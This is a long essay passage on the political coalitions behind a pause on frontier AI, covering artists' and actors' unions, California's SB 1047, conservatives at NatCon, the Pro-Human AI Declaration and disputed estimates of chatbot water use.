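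Elmore thinks a pause resolves the feud because both sides would benefit from one. That is mostly right about the demand for a pause, but it doesn't address DAIR's complaint about who decides what happens afterwards. A supporter of Gebru and Torres would also not accept a pause that ended with a safe superintelligence.

Safety researchers disagree about how much their differences with ethics activists matter. Some think ethics activists would be better allies than national conservatives, since they have already supported some technical safety work and are more likely to accept international control of computing power. They don't expect ethics activists to support research into the welfare of AI systems. Others consider all such differences trivial compared with stopping AGI, and would welcome anyone who agrees that it should be stopped.

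Campaigners have since moved closer together than scholars have. In February 2026 PauseAI marched in London with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms. But scholars were still arguing about TESCREAL that May, when the philosopher Seth Lazar called the idea "highly polemical" and said it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical was "in the eye of the beholder".

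## Artists, actors and unions as allies, 2023 to 2024

Artists and actors had complaints about AI that were easier to act on than a warning about extinction. They could name the company that had taken their work or the studio that wanted to scan their faces, and ask a judge, an employer or a legislature for a remedy. In 2023 and 2024 they got some of what they wanted. The main American actors' union also campaigned for a bill about catastrophic risk, even though the bill had very little to do with acting.

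### Consent, payment and digital copies

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over how studios would use AI. The actors' strike lasted 118 days, and AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*. A studio that has scanned an actor could in principle put her in any number of later films without hiring her again. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won concessions on these digital replicas and then pushed for laws that built on those concessions.

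In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on digital replicas of performers at the headquarters of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to the union, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died. The state senate had passed AB 2602 by 37 to 1. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024) that he wanted "strong guardrails around licensing". He evidently expected studios to use replicas and wanted performers to control the terms.

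Illustrators, writers and musicians cared more about training data. In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex published a one-sentence statement calling the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI "a major, unjust threat" to the people who made them, and saying it must not be permitted. Signatories included Kazuo Ishiguro, Julianne Moore and all five members of Radiohead (The Art Newspaper, 2024). The statement eventually drew nearly 50,000 signatures, according to Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*. Newton-Rex also cited a survey in which 66 per cent of respondents thought AI companies should need permission to train on publicly available data. That figure does not measure how many of them would accept a worse or more expensive chatbot in return.

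Newton-Rex does not seem anti-technology. He co-founded an AI music company in 2014 and later worked at Stability AI, which makes image and audio generators. Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* reports that he resigned because the company claimed it could legally train on copyrighted work without paying. He now runs a non-profit that certifies AI companies for fairer use of training data, according to TechRadar's *Kevin Bacon, Julianne Moore, Thom Yorke, and 10K+ creators sign warning* (2024). Butterick takes a similar position in *Will AI obliterate the rule of law*. Writing as a professional artist, he says AI companies are welcome to compete with human artists as long as they obey the law.

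### What these demands would do to frontier training

The table compares the main demands with a pause. The effects are estimates because they would depend on how a legislature or court worded each rule.

| Demand | Frontier training | Image and voice tools | Large AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission and payment for training data | More expensive and perhaps slower, because language models also learn from copyrighted writing | More expensive to build | Could gain, because they can afford licences |
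| Disclosure of training data | Little direct effect, though it helps owners to sue | The same | Easier for them than for small developers |
| Consent for digital replicas | No effect | Restricts one use | Little effect |
| Contract limits on replacing workers | No direct effect, but AI becomes less profitable | Fewer customers among studios | Lose some sales |
| A pause on frontier AI | Stops | Existing tools keep running | Can't advance, but rivals can't overtake them |

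The demand for permission and payment is the only one that might slow frontier training much, and the history of AI music suggests that it would cause a delay at most. Music companies have long enforced copyright more aggressively than visual artists have. One commenter on LessWrong thought this had probably made Dance Diffusion, a music generator, more of a hassle to build than the image generator Stable Diffusion. Yet by late 2025 Politico's newsletter on Californian technology carried a joke about an AI-generated song at the top of the country charts.

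A licensing rule could also help some creators much more than others. *Publishers Sign Petition Condemning Theft by AI Companies* (Publishers Weekly, 2024) reports that the Association of American Publishers also signed Newton-Rex's statement. A publisher can license thousands of books in one deal, while an illustrator who sells her work piece by piece has much less bargaining power. Since Matrice Jacobine expected licensing to favour the large AI companies, the rule might suit big firms in both publishing and AI.

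During the Effective Altruism Forum's debate in September 2023, one organiser asked safety funders to pay for creators' lawsuits in Europe. A supporter compared this to environmentalists backing villagers who sue a coal plant for spoiling their view. The villagers don't care about carbon emissions, but they might still stop the plant. A critic replied that nuisance lawsuits would turn sympathetic employees at AI companies against the safety movement and probably achieve very little.

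### Safety researchers who welcomed the tools

Some people who feared superintelligence thought the artists were wrong. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a LessWrong post written soon after Grace's essay on slowing AI, sympathises with artists who lose their income but considers nearly free, personalised entertainment too valuable to give up. The post objects to helping artists pass the laws they want, but not to telling them "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason".

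AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms. Restricting only data would still let computing power and algorithms improve, and it would change the kind of AI that companies build. In the post's most extreme example, a model that could learn only from works in the public domain might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Safety researchers might also lose data they needed for alignment, and a bad law could be very hard to replace with a better one.

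Several readers thought this misrepresented the artists, who mostly wanted companies to ask permission and pay. One doubted that alignment research needed the artists' pictures, since it would rely more on people's ratings and feedback. Another had heard no artist demand limits on the vast amount of ordinary writing that language models learn from. That objection is weaker now that novelists and publishers have signed the 2024 statement. But one reader made a good point by asking how a copyright law would hurt alignment research more than dangerous research, since safety researchers would still gain time if the law slowed both equally.

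Another commenter described a danger that also applies to lifting a pause. Suppose any very powerful AI takes a certain amount of data and computing power to build, and a safe one takes more because the safeguards add work. A limit below both amounts gives people more time. But if governments relax the limit gradually, companies will at some point have enough to build the unsafe kind but not the safe kind. The commenter was unsure whether safe AI would need more, since a good theory of alignment might also make the system more efficient.

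The post made an exception for people who thought very powerful AI was less than five years away. For them, helping friendly groups pass badly designed laws would be "desperate, but sensible". Five years from December 2022 is the end of 2027, so someone who expects superintelligence by then could accept the whole argument and still join the artists.

Other readers just liked using AI. One illustrated role-playing games with an image generator while the players were still deciding where to go, which no artist could have done in time. This reader's friends from art school seemed more excited than worried, but a few friends in a pub are not a representative sample.

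### Artists who distrusted the warnings

In the same discussion, a commenter who was happy to be called a Luddite denied that cheap entertainment was so valuable and thought voters should decide whether people could still live as artists. This objection applies to a safe superintelligence as well as a dangerous one. A researcher who hopes AI will eventually free everyone from work wants something different from many artists, who would like to keep working.

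The two groups also expect different things from the technology. The Human Artistry Campaign (2025), an alliance of creators' groups, calls developments in AI "exciting" but says AI "can never replace human expression and artistry". A person who fears superintelligence presumably expects machines to write better songs than people do. An artist who thinks that is impossible can hear warnings about superintelligence as advertising for AI. The comedian Adam Conover said much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", though he also thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks.

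PauseAI had trouble recruiting artists in large numbers. One of its organisers persuaded the administrators of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organiser never worked out why. It may be partly because the demand was too remote. Transformer argues that protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only a limited number of people.

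### The campaign for SB 1047

SB 1047 was a Californian bill by Senator Scott Wiener about disasters such as AI-assisted pandemics and cyberattacks. It would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards of their own choosing, share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. An earlier version, analysed in a State Assembly committee, would also have required operators of computer clusters to check who their customers were. The bill would not have imposed a pause, since a company that took precautions could have gone on training larger models.

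SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate over SB 1047 until the legislature had passed it, then wrote to Governor Newsom urging him to sign it. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) published the letter alongside others from the National Organization for Women and Fund Her. The union was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about entertainment, and had never before campaigned for one outside its industry. On 24 September, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians also wrote to Newsom. They thanked him for two laws on digital replicas and argued that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024).

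The performers already had their own laws by then, so they weren't supporting SB 1047 in exchange for them. This is fairly good evidence that they meant what they wrote. But the union joined too late to add anything about deepfakes or copyright to the bill, so we can't tell from this campaign whether artists would widen a law they had helped draft.

The performers were also friendlier to technology than some safety researchers would have expected. They praised AI's "dazzling potential", and Jason Winston George, a member of the union's board, said he was not afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt suggested that technology companies move as fast as they could while being careful not to break anything, a pace PauseAI would have found much too fast.

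Some people still misunderstood what SB 1047 was for. Crimmins, in *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*, wrote that it would "further limit deepfakes", which it did not directly address. NAVA (2024), the American voice actors' association, published a joint appeal to Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a separate bill requiring developers to disclose information about their training data.

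Governor Newsom of California signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using AI in a high-risk setting, while applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. To a pro-technology safety researcher, the focus on the largest models was the bill's best feature. A bill about risky uses would have met Newsom's second objection, but it would also have regulated many more companies and much more ordinary software.

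Newsom may have had other reasons. The week before, he had said that California dominated AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Before the veto, one person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that people would think he had dealt with AI. This comes from a single anonymous source, but mixed coalitions do have this weakness, because a politician can give the actors a popular law that is politically easy to sign, refuse the harder one, and still claim to have listened.

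The safety researchers gained supporters but did not get their law. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' list of supporters, which includes unions of service workers, food workers and ironworkers, the California Federation of Labor Unions, and more than 180 artists. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is hard to say how much the actors influenced that outcome.

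In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says SB 1047's supporters should have been franker. He complains that politicians saw the bill as an attempt at regulatory capture in a normal young industry rather than as a bill about extinction. In the comments, he says he would have designed it openly around that threat, though he recalls thinking this would make it less likely to pass. A critic replied that a stricter bill would only have been easier to attack. A franker bill might also have lost allies like Conover, who supported SB 1047 without believing in a robot uprising.

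### Unions after the veto

Sean Astin, who had sent Newsom a long personal letter supporting SB 1047, later became SAG-AFTRA's president. In October 2025 he and Crabtree-Ireland welcomed SB 683, another California law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*. Copyright campaigners had a worse year, and by the end of it entertainment workers were pleading with California's legislators for help. One of their proposals, AB 412, would let copyright owners sue developers that ignore requests about their training data. The petition *Artists & Creators Must Have Transparency NOW!* supports the bill and asks for the right to know how, where and when companies use creators' works.

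Creators and safety researchers also shared an interest in preserving state AI laws. In May 2025 the Human Artistry Campaign opposed a proposal in Congress to override state and local rules on AI. The override threatened protections against deepfakes, and it would have been just as harmful to efforts to pass another bill like SB 1047. Unions still campaigned mostly on likenesses, pay and jobs, but in early 2026 some also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, alongside religious conservatives.

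## Religious and national conservatives join, 2025 to early 2026

Religious and national conservatives joined the pause coalition late, but they had more influence in Washington than most of its other members. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025, so a federal law to slow AI would need Republican votes. Many of these conservatives objected to much more than superintelligence, and some opposed the future that safety researchers hoped a pause would protect.

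### Attacks on AI at the National Conservatism conference

The National Conservatism conference (NatCon) is an annual meeting of the American nationalist right. About 1,200 people registered for the one in Washington in September 2025. Nguyen (2025) reported in The Verge article *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half of its panels were explicitly about technology. Speakers accused technology companies of damaging children's minds, universities, national defence and the Christian faith. Some accepted that AI might do some good if managed properly, while others thought developing it further would be "civilizational suicide".

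Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and one of the few optimists there, told Nguyen that the hostility went back years. Conservatives believed, correctly in his view, that technology companies were suppressing their opinions. Elon Musk had won some of them over with his chatbot Grok, then lost them when he added sexual companions to it.

Michael Toscano, who works on technology at the Institute for Family Studies, rejected the argument that America must build AI quickly to beat China. He thought accepting it would require parents to give up a happier future for their children. He also made a suggestion that was unusual at a right-wing conference, that conservatives should learn from trade unions because unions have long experience of confronting new machines.

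The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had once felt strange learning from opponents of GM crops, gave a speech much closer to what safety researchers believe. He put the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50 per cent and called for a worldwide ban. But he had noticed that the prospect of extinction leaves many audiences unmoved, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if everyone survived. He said AI tutors would teach children Californian values, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, no human partner could compete with an artificial one, and people would worship the machine as a false god.

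These other arguments are objections to a superintelligence that works as its builders intend. Someone who accepted only these arguments would have no reason to lift the ban once scientists learned how to make superintelligence safe, and would then be campaigning against people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Miller's views are milder than his speech. A reader asked online whether he opposed transhumanism and atheism, and suggested that it was manipulative to talk as if he did. Miller replied that he was an agnostic who accepted embryo screening and modest genetic changes that made people healthier or smarter, but opposed the radical replacement of humanity by machines. The distinction is reasonable, but few people at NatCon probably noticed it, because he had told an executive there that the AI industry consisted largely of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists".

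Ball worried about where this kind of language would lead. He thought people could sensibly discuss making chatbots safer for children, but not if their real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

### The LessWrong argument about allying with them

*MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, a LessWrong post of excerpts from Nguyen's article, started an argument about whether to work with these conservatives. One commenter said that America had allied with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and that when someone offers to help save the world, "you hold your nose and shake their hand". Another welcomed anyone who supported "stop building AGI", whatever their reason, and said conservatives didn't need to help with technical safety research as long as somebody else was doing it.

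A critic of the alliance thought the two sides had much too little in common. Someone had listed eleven complaints from the article, including mass unemployment, sexual chatbots and rule by unaccountable technology executives, and agreed with many of them. The critic replied that almost none concerned safety, and that most would lead to limits on where people could use AI, while few would lead to limits on developing it. The critic also doubted that nationalists, some of whom want America to leave the United Nations, would support joint control of computing power with China.

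That last objection is serious for anyone who thinks a lasting pause requires a treaty. Miller had partly answered it in his speech, arguing that America and China were racing off the same cliff and that both would stop once they saw it. But, as another commenter pointed out, he is already part of the AI safety community, so his opinion shows little about what other nationalists would accept.

The commenter dr_s worried instead that the movement followed Donald Trump personally. If Trump decided he liked AI, dr_s thought, many of these allies would disappear, and a company could satisfy others by training a chatbot to share their politics. But dr_s trusted the Catholic Church to be fairly consistent and would gladly have allied with it. Miller asked how many Trump supporters dr_s had actually spoken to about AI.

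The conference was some evidence against dr_s's argument, because the speakers attacked AI even though Trump had already backed Stargate, an enormous programme of data centres. But criticising a policy at a conference is much easier than voting against a president.

People also had reasons for reluctance unrelated to AI. The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* describes speakers railing against mass immigration, Marxism and wokeness, and Miller had compared superintelligences to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs. He had also listed "Rationalists" among the members of a "millenarian cult" that looked to superintelligence for salvation. One LessWrong reader was baffled that Miller, while trying to build an alliance, had insulted the community that did much of the early thinking about AI risk. Miller replied that he had only meant the groups overlapped.

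### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

The Institute's list of initial signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

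The Institute's 2023 letter asked for a halt of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Statement sets no threshold and no minimum or maximum length. Its prohibition stays until both conditions are met, so anyone who wants to keep it benefits from delay in meeting them. This difference matters to people who fear a permanent ban, and the arrangement is close to the one Matthew Barnett feared in 2023.

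The Statement is also narrower than PauseAI's proposal because it covers only superintelligence. A company could train a model well beyond GPT-4 without violating it, as long as the model did not far exceed human ability in nearly everything. A pro-technology person could therefore find the Statement easier to sign but worry more about how its ban would end.

### The New Orleans meeting

About 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026, at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Conservative academics and church leaders attended alongside union officials and the progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president.

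At a 2017 meeting held by the Institute in Asilomar, California, researchers and executives had agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Ray Kurzweil were among those who endorsed them. This time the Institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said companies' views tended to dominate any meeting they attended because of their size and money. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, said some of their former colleagues now ran companies that put the race to AGI ahead of safety.

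Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Bannon's programme, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly the guests agreed on matters such as children's chatbots and autonomous weapons. Even the least popular principle was approved by 94 per cent of those present. That figure is weaker evidence of agreement because the Institute chose the guests and organisers had drafted the text at earlier workshops. Participants remember telling each other that if they got AI wrong, they would not get to debate anything else, which is a good reason to leave divisive subjects off the list.

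As a result, the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders supported it. So did the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body from the AFL-CIO, which some reports mistakenly said had joined. In its own statement, the institute refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable and asked for stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection.

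The Institute commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters to show that the public agreed, and published the results in *New Poll* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge with strong oversight, while 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The survey can't measure how much people would give up for either option, because they only chose between statements that a campaigner had written. But if the 69 per cent meant what they said, most of the public would accept superintelligence once it was proved safe, and the Statement's condition of public support might be easier to meet than its critics expect.

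### What the Declaration would restrict

The Declaration has 33 principles under five headings, and only one of them mentions superintelligence. That one repeats the prohibition from October 2025, with the same two conditions. The rest would reach much further:

- Keeping humans in charge: powerful AI systems would need an off-switch. Nobody could design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Some highly autonomous systems would need outside review before anyone developed them.
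- Avoiding concentration of power: governments would have to prevent AI monopolies and refuse to bail out AI companies. Major decisions about how AI changes work would need democratic support, which might restrict an employer who wanted to automate a call centre.
- Protecting the human experience: companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts, label realistic AI content, and stop making products that cause compulsive use. They could not use emotional attachment to exploit children.
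- Human agency and liberty: AI systems could not have legal personhood, and nobody could design one that deserved it. People could have their personal data deleted from training sets and from systems already in use.
- Responsibility and accountability for AI companies: developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophes or illegally targeted children. AI that gives medical, legal or financial advice would have a professional's duties to the client.

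This partly confirms Matrice Jacobine's prediction that a mixed coalition would pursue policies with little connection to extinction, since most of the list concerns products people already use. But the coalition asked for labels rather than a ban on image generators, and many of its demands resemble rules that already apply to other industries. The Declaration makes a comparison with drugs when it asks for chatbot testing. This may worry pro-technology readers most, since Yudkowsky used slow drug approval as his example of over-breadth. The harm from such a rule would depend on whether testing took a week or several years.

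The Declaration's prohibition on superintelligence has conditions for ending it, but its bans on self-improving designs and on building AI that deserves personhood have none. A transhumanist who hopes that digital minds will one day share the future would lose that prospect permanently, even if scientists and the public later agreed that superintelligence was safe. Holly Elmore, who fears that companies may create conscious AI by accident, might welcome the personhood ban. But if a company broke that ban and built such a system, the Declaration would still deny the system any legal standing.

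Most signatories probably did not weigh every clause, because they agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles. The Institute wrote the preamble by itself, according to *Keep The Future Human* (2026). In the preamble, the Institute complains that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". People who fear superintelligence have good reason to object to replacing humanity, but altering it is more or less what transhumanists have always wanted. Three years earlier, DAIR had rejected the Institute's pause letter partly because it thought the Institute wanted a posthuman future.

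The Institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, quotes Toscano accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, sounded much more like a techno-optimist. According to Dawn, he told reporters that AI had "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish like never before".

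### Why religious conservatives object to transhumanism

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute opened NatCon by defining conservatism as concern for human dignity and flourishing, and concluded that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". Catholic writers have since explained this position in much more detail.

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. He presented it himself, and Wikipedia's article on the encyclical reports that the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah attended. Leo XIV (2026) describes AI as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and discusses transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives behind AI's development. In the Catholic account, posthumanists go further than transhumanists because they want to erase the boundary between people and machines.

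One Catholic objection to transhumanism is that it devalues the body. Joseph Meaney, in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, calls transhumanism a form of "neo-Gnosticism", after ancient sects that valued the spirit and regarded the body as a prison. Catholics believe that God took on a human body and its weakness to save people, so they cannot treat the body as a defective container for the mind. *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), by the Vatican's theological commission, likewise discusses shaping an identity "starting from the body given". People who do not share this religious belief have little reason to accept the objection.

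Leo's warning about the weak is easier for a secular reader to share. He writes that if people see the ordinary human condition as an obstacle, they may start to think that some lives are worth less than others. They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress and place the burden on the most vulnerable. Gebru and Torres make a similar complaint from the left when they connect transhumanism with eugenics. A transhumanist can correctly reply that wanting to cure a condition does not imply contempt for the people who have it, but that doesn't rule out the danger.

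Leo agrees with transhumanists that people are meant to exceed their present nature, but he thinks they do this through love and God's grace, and that trying to do it by engineering misunderstands what they lack. The Christian transhumanist essay *On the Magnificence of Humanity* accepts much of the encyclical but argues that Christians also need ideas from transhumanism to deal with new technology. One reader of the essay asked whether "more fully human" would be a better aim, since "more than human" seemed to imply that God's creating humans had not been enough. Religious opinion therefore varies, though Christian transhumanists seem to be a small minority.

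Cardinal Fernandez, who helped present the encyclical, quotes its conclusion that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed" (Fernandez 2026). Safety researchers agree that humanity must not be replaced, but a safe superintelligence would by definition surpass people, even if it cured their diseases and left them in charge.

The Pope wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from monopolies, opening it to public debate and preventing it from dominating people. He is not anti-technology in any ordinary sense. A company could keep developing AI under the conditions he describes, so a Catholic can follow the encyclical closely without supporting a pause.

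### Disputes that a pause would leave open

None of the 33 principles deals with enhancing people, choosing embryos or extending life. The table shows where the two sides would probably disagree, although neither is unanimous.

| Question | Many transhumanists | Many religious conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Should healthy adults be able to enhance their bodies or minds? | Yes, by personal choice | No, though they accept treatment for disease |
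| Should parents be able to select embryos? | Yes, for health and often for intelligence | No, and Catholics object to creating and discarding embryos at all |
| Should research try to defeat ageing? | Yes, and this is a main reason for wanting AI | They welcome better medicine but reject escape from death as a goal |
| Should adults be able to have AI companions? | Yes, if they want them | No, or only with strict limits, to protect marriage and family |

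The coalition could separate after winning a pause, and its members could then argue about embryos in ordinary politics, as people did in the time of Rifkin and the Kass council. Embryo selection has opponents whether or not safety researchers work with them. The alliance does harm on this issue only if it gives those opponents more power or leads voters to think that changing people is much the same as replacing them.

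The dispute over embryo selection is harder to postpone than the others because some people want to use the technology to end the pause. Yudkowsky hopes that enhancing human intelligence would produce researchers able to solve alignment. Religious allies might therefore help win the pause and then oppose the research meant to make it safe to lift. The first researchers born through embryo selection would need more than twenty years to grow up. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but many religious allies would object to that too.

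AI companions could divide the coalition sooner. Nearly everyone in it wants to protect children from manipulative chatbots, but a law that also covered adults would alarm libertarians while pleasing those who worry about marriage. It would also do nothing about superintelligence.

### Whether a varied coalition has more influence

Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers and helped to draft the Declaration, joined because her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself. She thought they would be nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some Republicans wanted the same thing.

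Her reasoning is plausible. A legislator can dismiss a union's demand as left-wing, or an evangelical church's as right-wing, but can't so easily dismiss a demand that both make. Broad support probably matters most when voters are paying attention to the issue, and less on obscure technical questions. Keeping such different allies together also takes time and compromise.

It is hard to tell how much having varied supporters helps a bill pass, because an uncontroversial bill may attract varied supporters and also pass easily without their making much difference. SB 1047 was controversial, and Governor Newsom vetoed it despite support from actors, unions and women's groups.

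Legislators also vote on particular bills, so the Declaration's supporters would have to agree on the wording of one, which is harder than supporting the spirit of 33 principles.

### Humans First

Humans First tried to unite the left and right in one organisation. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and held a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026. Joe Allen represented the right, and Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the audience included AI engineers worried about human creativity and neighbours worried about their electricity bills. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, who was shaping Trump's AI policy, called the group "a censorship power play" on social media.

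The organisers told the audience that the group was nonpartisan, although its social media accounts were full of its Trump-supporting members, according to Spitfire News. A month later they gave up on being nonpartisan and relaunched it as a group of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy". Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, became its leader. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes her saying that a joint group was a great idea in theory, but that the left and right worked and talked in completely different ways.

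Some Trump supporters wondered whether effective altruists were using a conservative group to promote their own programme, because the Center for AI Safety's project had received early money from Open Philanthropy. Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from the Center before she joined and had taken no money from Open Philanthropy's main funder. Whether or not they were right, an ally whose supporters distrust rich technologists can lose credibility by accepting their help. Safety researchers similarly fear losing credibility if they are associated with a religious campaign against technology.

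A looser alliance may still work where one joint organisation failed, because separate groups can sign the same declaration without sharing a leader or a vocabulary. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful new models before companies released them. This is much less than a pause, because companies could keep training models, and it would leave the decision to one politician. But Kremer had become involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults to kill themselves, yet her group asked for a rule aimed at frontier AI.

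## Data centres, water use and honesty about allies' arguments

Data centres have mobilised far more people than the risk of extinction from AI has. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centre projects by spring 2026, more than double the number three months earlier. Most of their members were worried about electricity bills, noise, land and water, and few were protesting against AI itself.

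Opponents of data centres are tempting allies for pause campaigners, because companies train frontier AI in data centres. But one of the most popular arguments against data centres, that chatbots waste enormous amounts of water, is mostly wrong as people usually state it. A campaigner who knows this could assert the claim anyway, share someone else's post about it, stay silent when an ally makes it, or march beside people who believe it. She could also use a true argument about water that is unrelated to her reasons for wanting a pause. These acts are not equally honest, and knowing how wrong the claim is helps in judging them.

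### A bottle of water for every email

In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with Shaolei Ren's research group at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that using GPT-4 to write a 100-word email consumes 519 millilitres of water, slightly more than a small bottle. People have since applied this figure to almost any question to any chatbot.

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water on site, and the power stations that supply them evaporate more. The Post estimated that one email uses 519 millilitres of water, assuming it takes 0.14 kilowatt-hours of electricity. That works out to 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is reasonable for cooling and generation together, but the electricity figure is doubtful.

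Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, about one four-hundredth of the Post's figure, and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 millilitres) of water. He gave no method, but the research group Epoch AI had independently estimated in February that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours. In August Google published figures for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres, along with its method.

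Both companies' water figures come to about one litre per kilowatt-hour, so they seem to include the water used for cooling but not for generating electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, and that generating this electricity consumed about 800 billion litres of water, or 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating Altman's 0.34 watt-hours takes another 1.5 millilitres, which brings the total to about 1.9 millilitres.

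In July 2025 the French company Mistral published a much higher estimate of 45 millilitres of water for a page-long answer from its chatbot, using a broader life-cycle method.

| Estimate | Water per response | Responses per half-litre bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post and Ren's group | 519 ml | About 1 |
| Mistral | 45 ml | 11 |
| Altman's figure plus power stations | 1.9 ml | About 260 |
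| Altman's figure | 0.32 ml | About 1,560 |
| Google | 0.26 ml | About 1,920 |

The companies have an interest in reporting low numbers, and a long answer or an automated coding task can use many times more water than a short question. But the Post's figure is more than ten times even Mistral's. By the middle estimate, someone who sends twenty average prompts a day uses about 38 millilitres of water. An average American uses around 310 litres a day at home, so the prompts add about 0.01 per cent.

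Small amounts could still add up. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 1.9 millilitres each, that is 4.75 million litres, or about what 4,200 American households use in a day. The Berkeley researchers estimated that all American data centres, most of which were doing something other than AI, consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023. The 800 billion litres from power stations bring the total to 866 billion. Irrigation in the United States consumed about 101,000 billion litres in 2015, according to the Geological Survey, so the data centres' total was less than one per cent of that. Their consumption is growing, though, and the Berkeley researchers expected the largest centres alone to consume 60 to 124 billion litres on site in 2028.

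### Masley's corrections

The most persistent critic of these claims is Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruist group in Washington and so comes from one of the communities that worry about extinction. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025), he argued that AI's water use is small both per user and nationally, and that journalists mislead readers by giving large totals in gallons without comparison.

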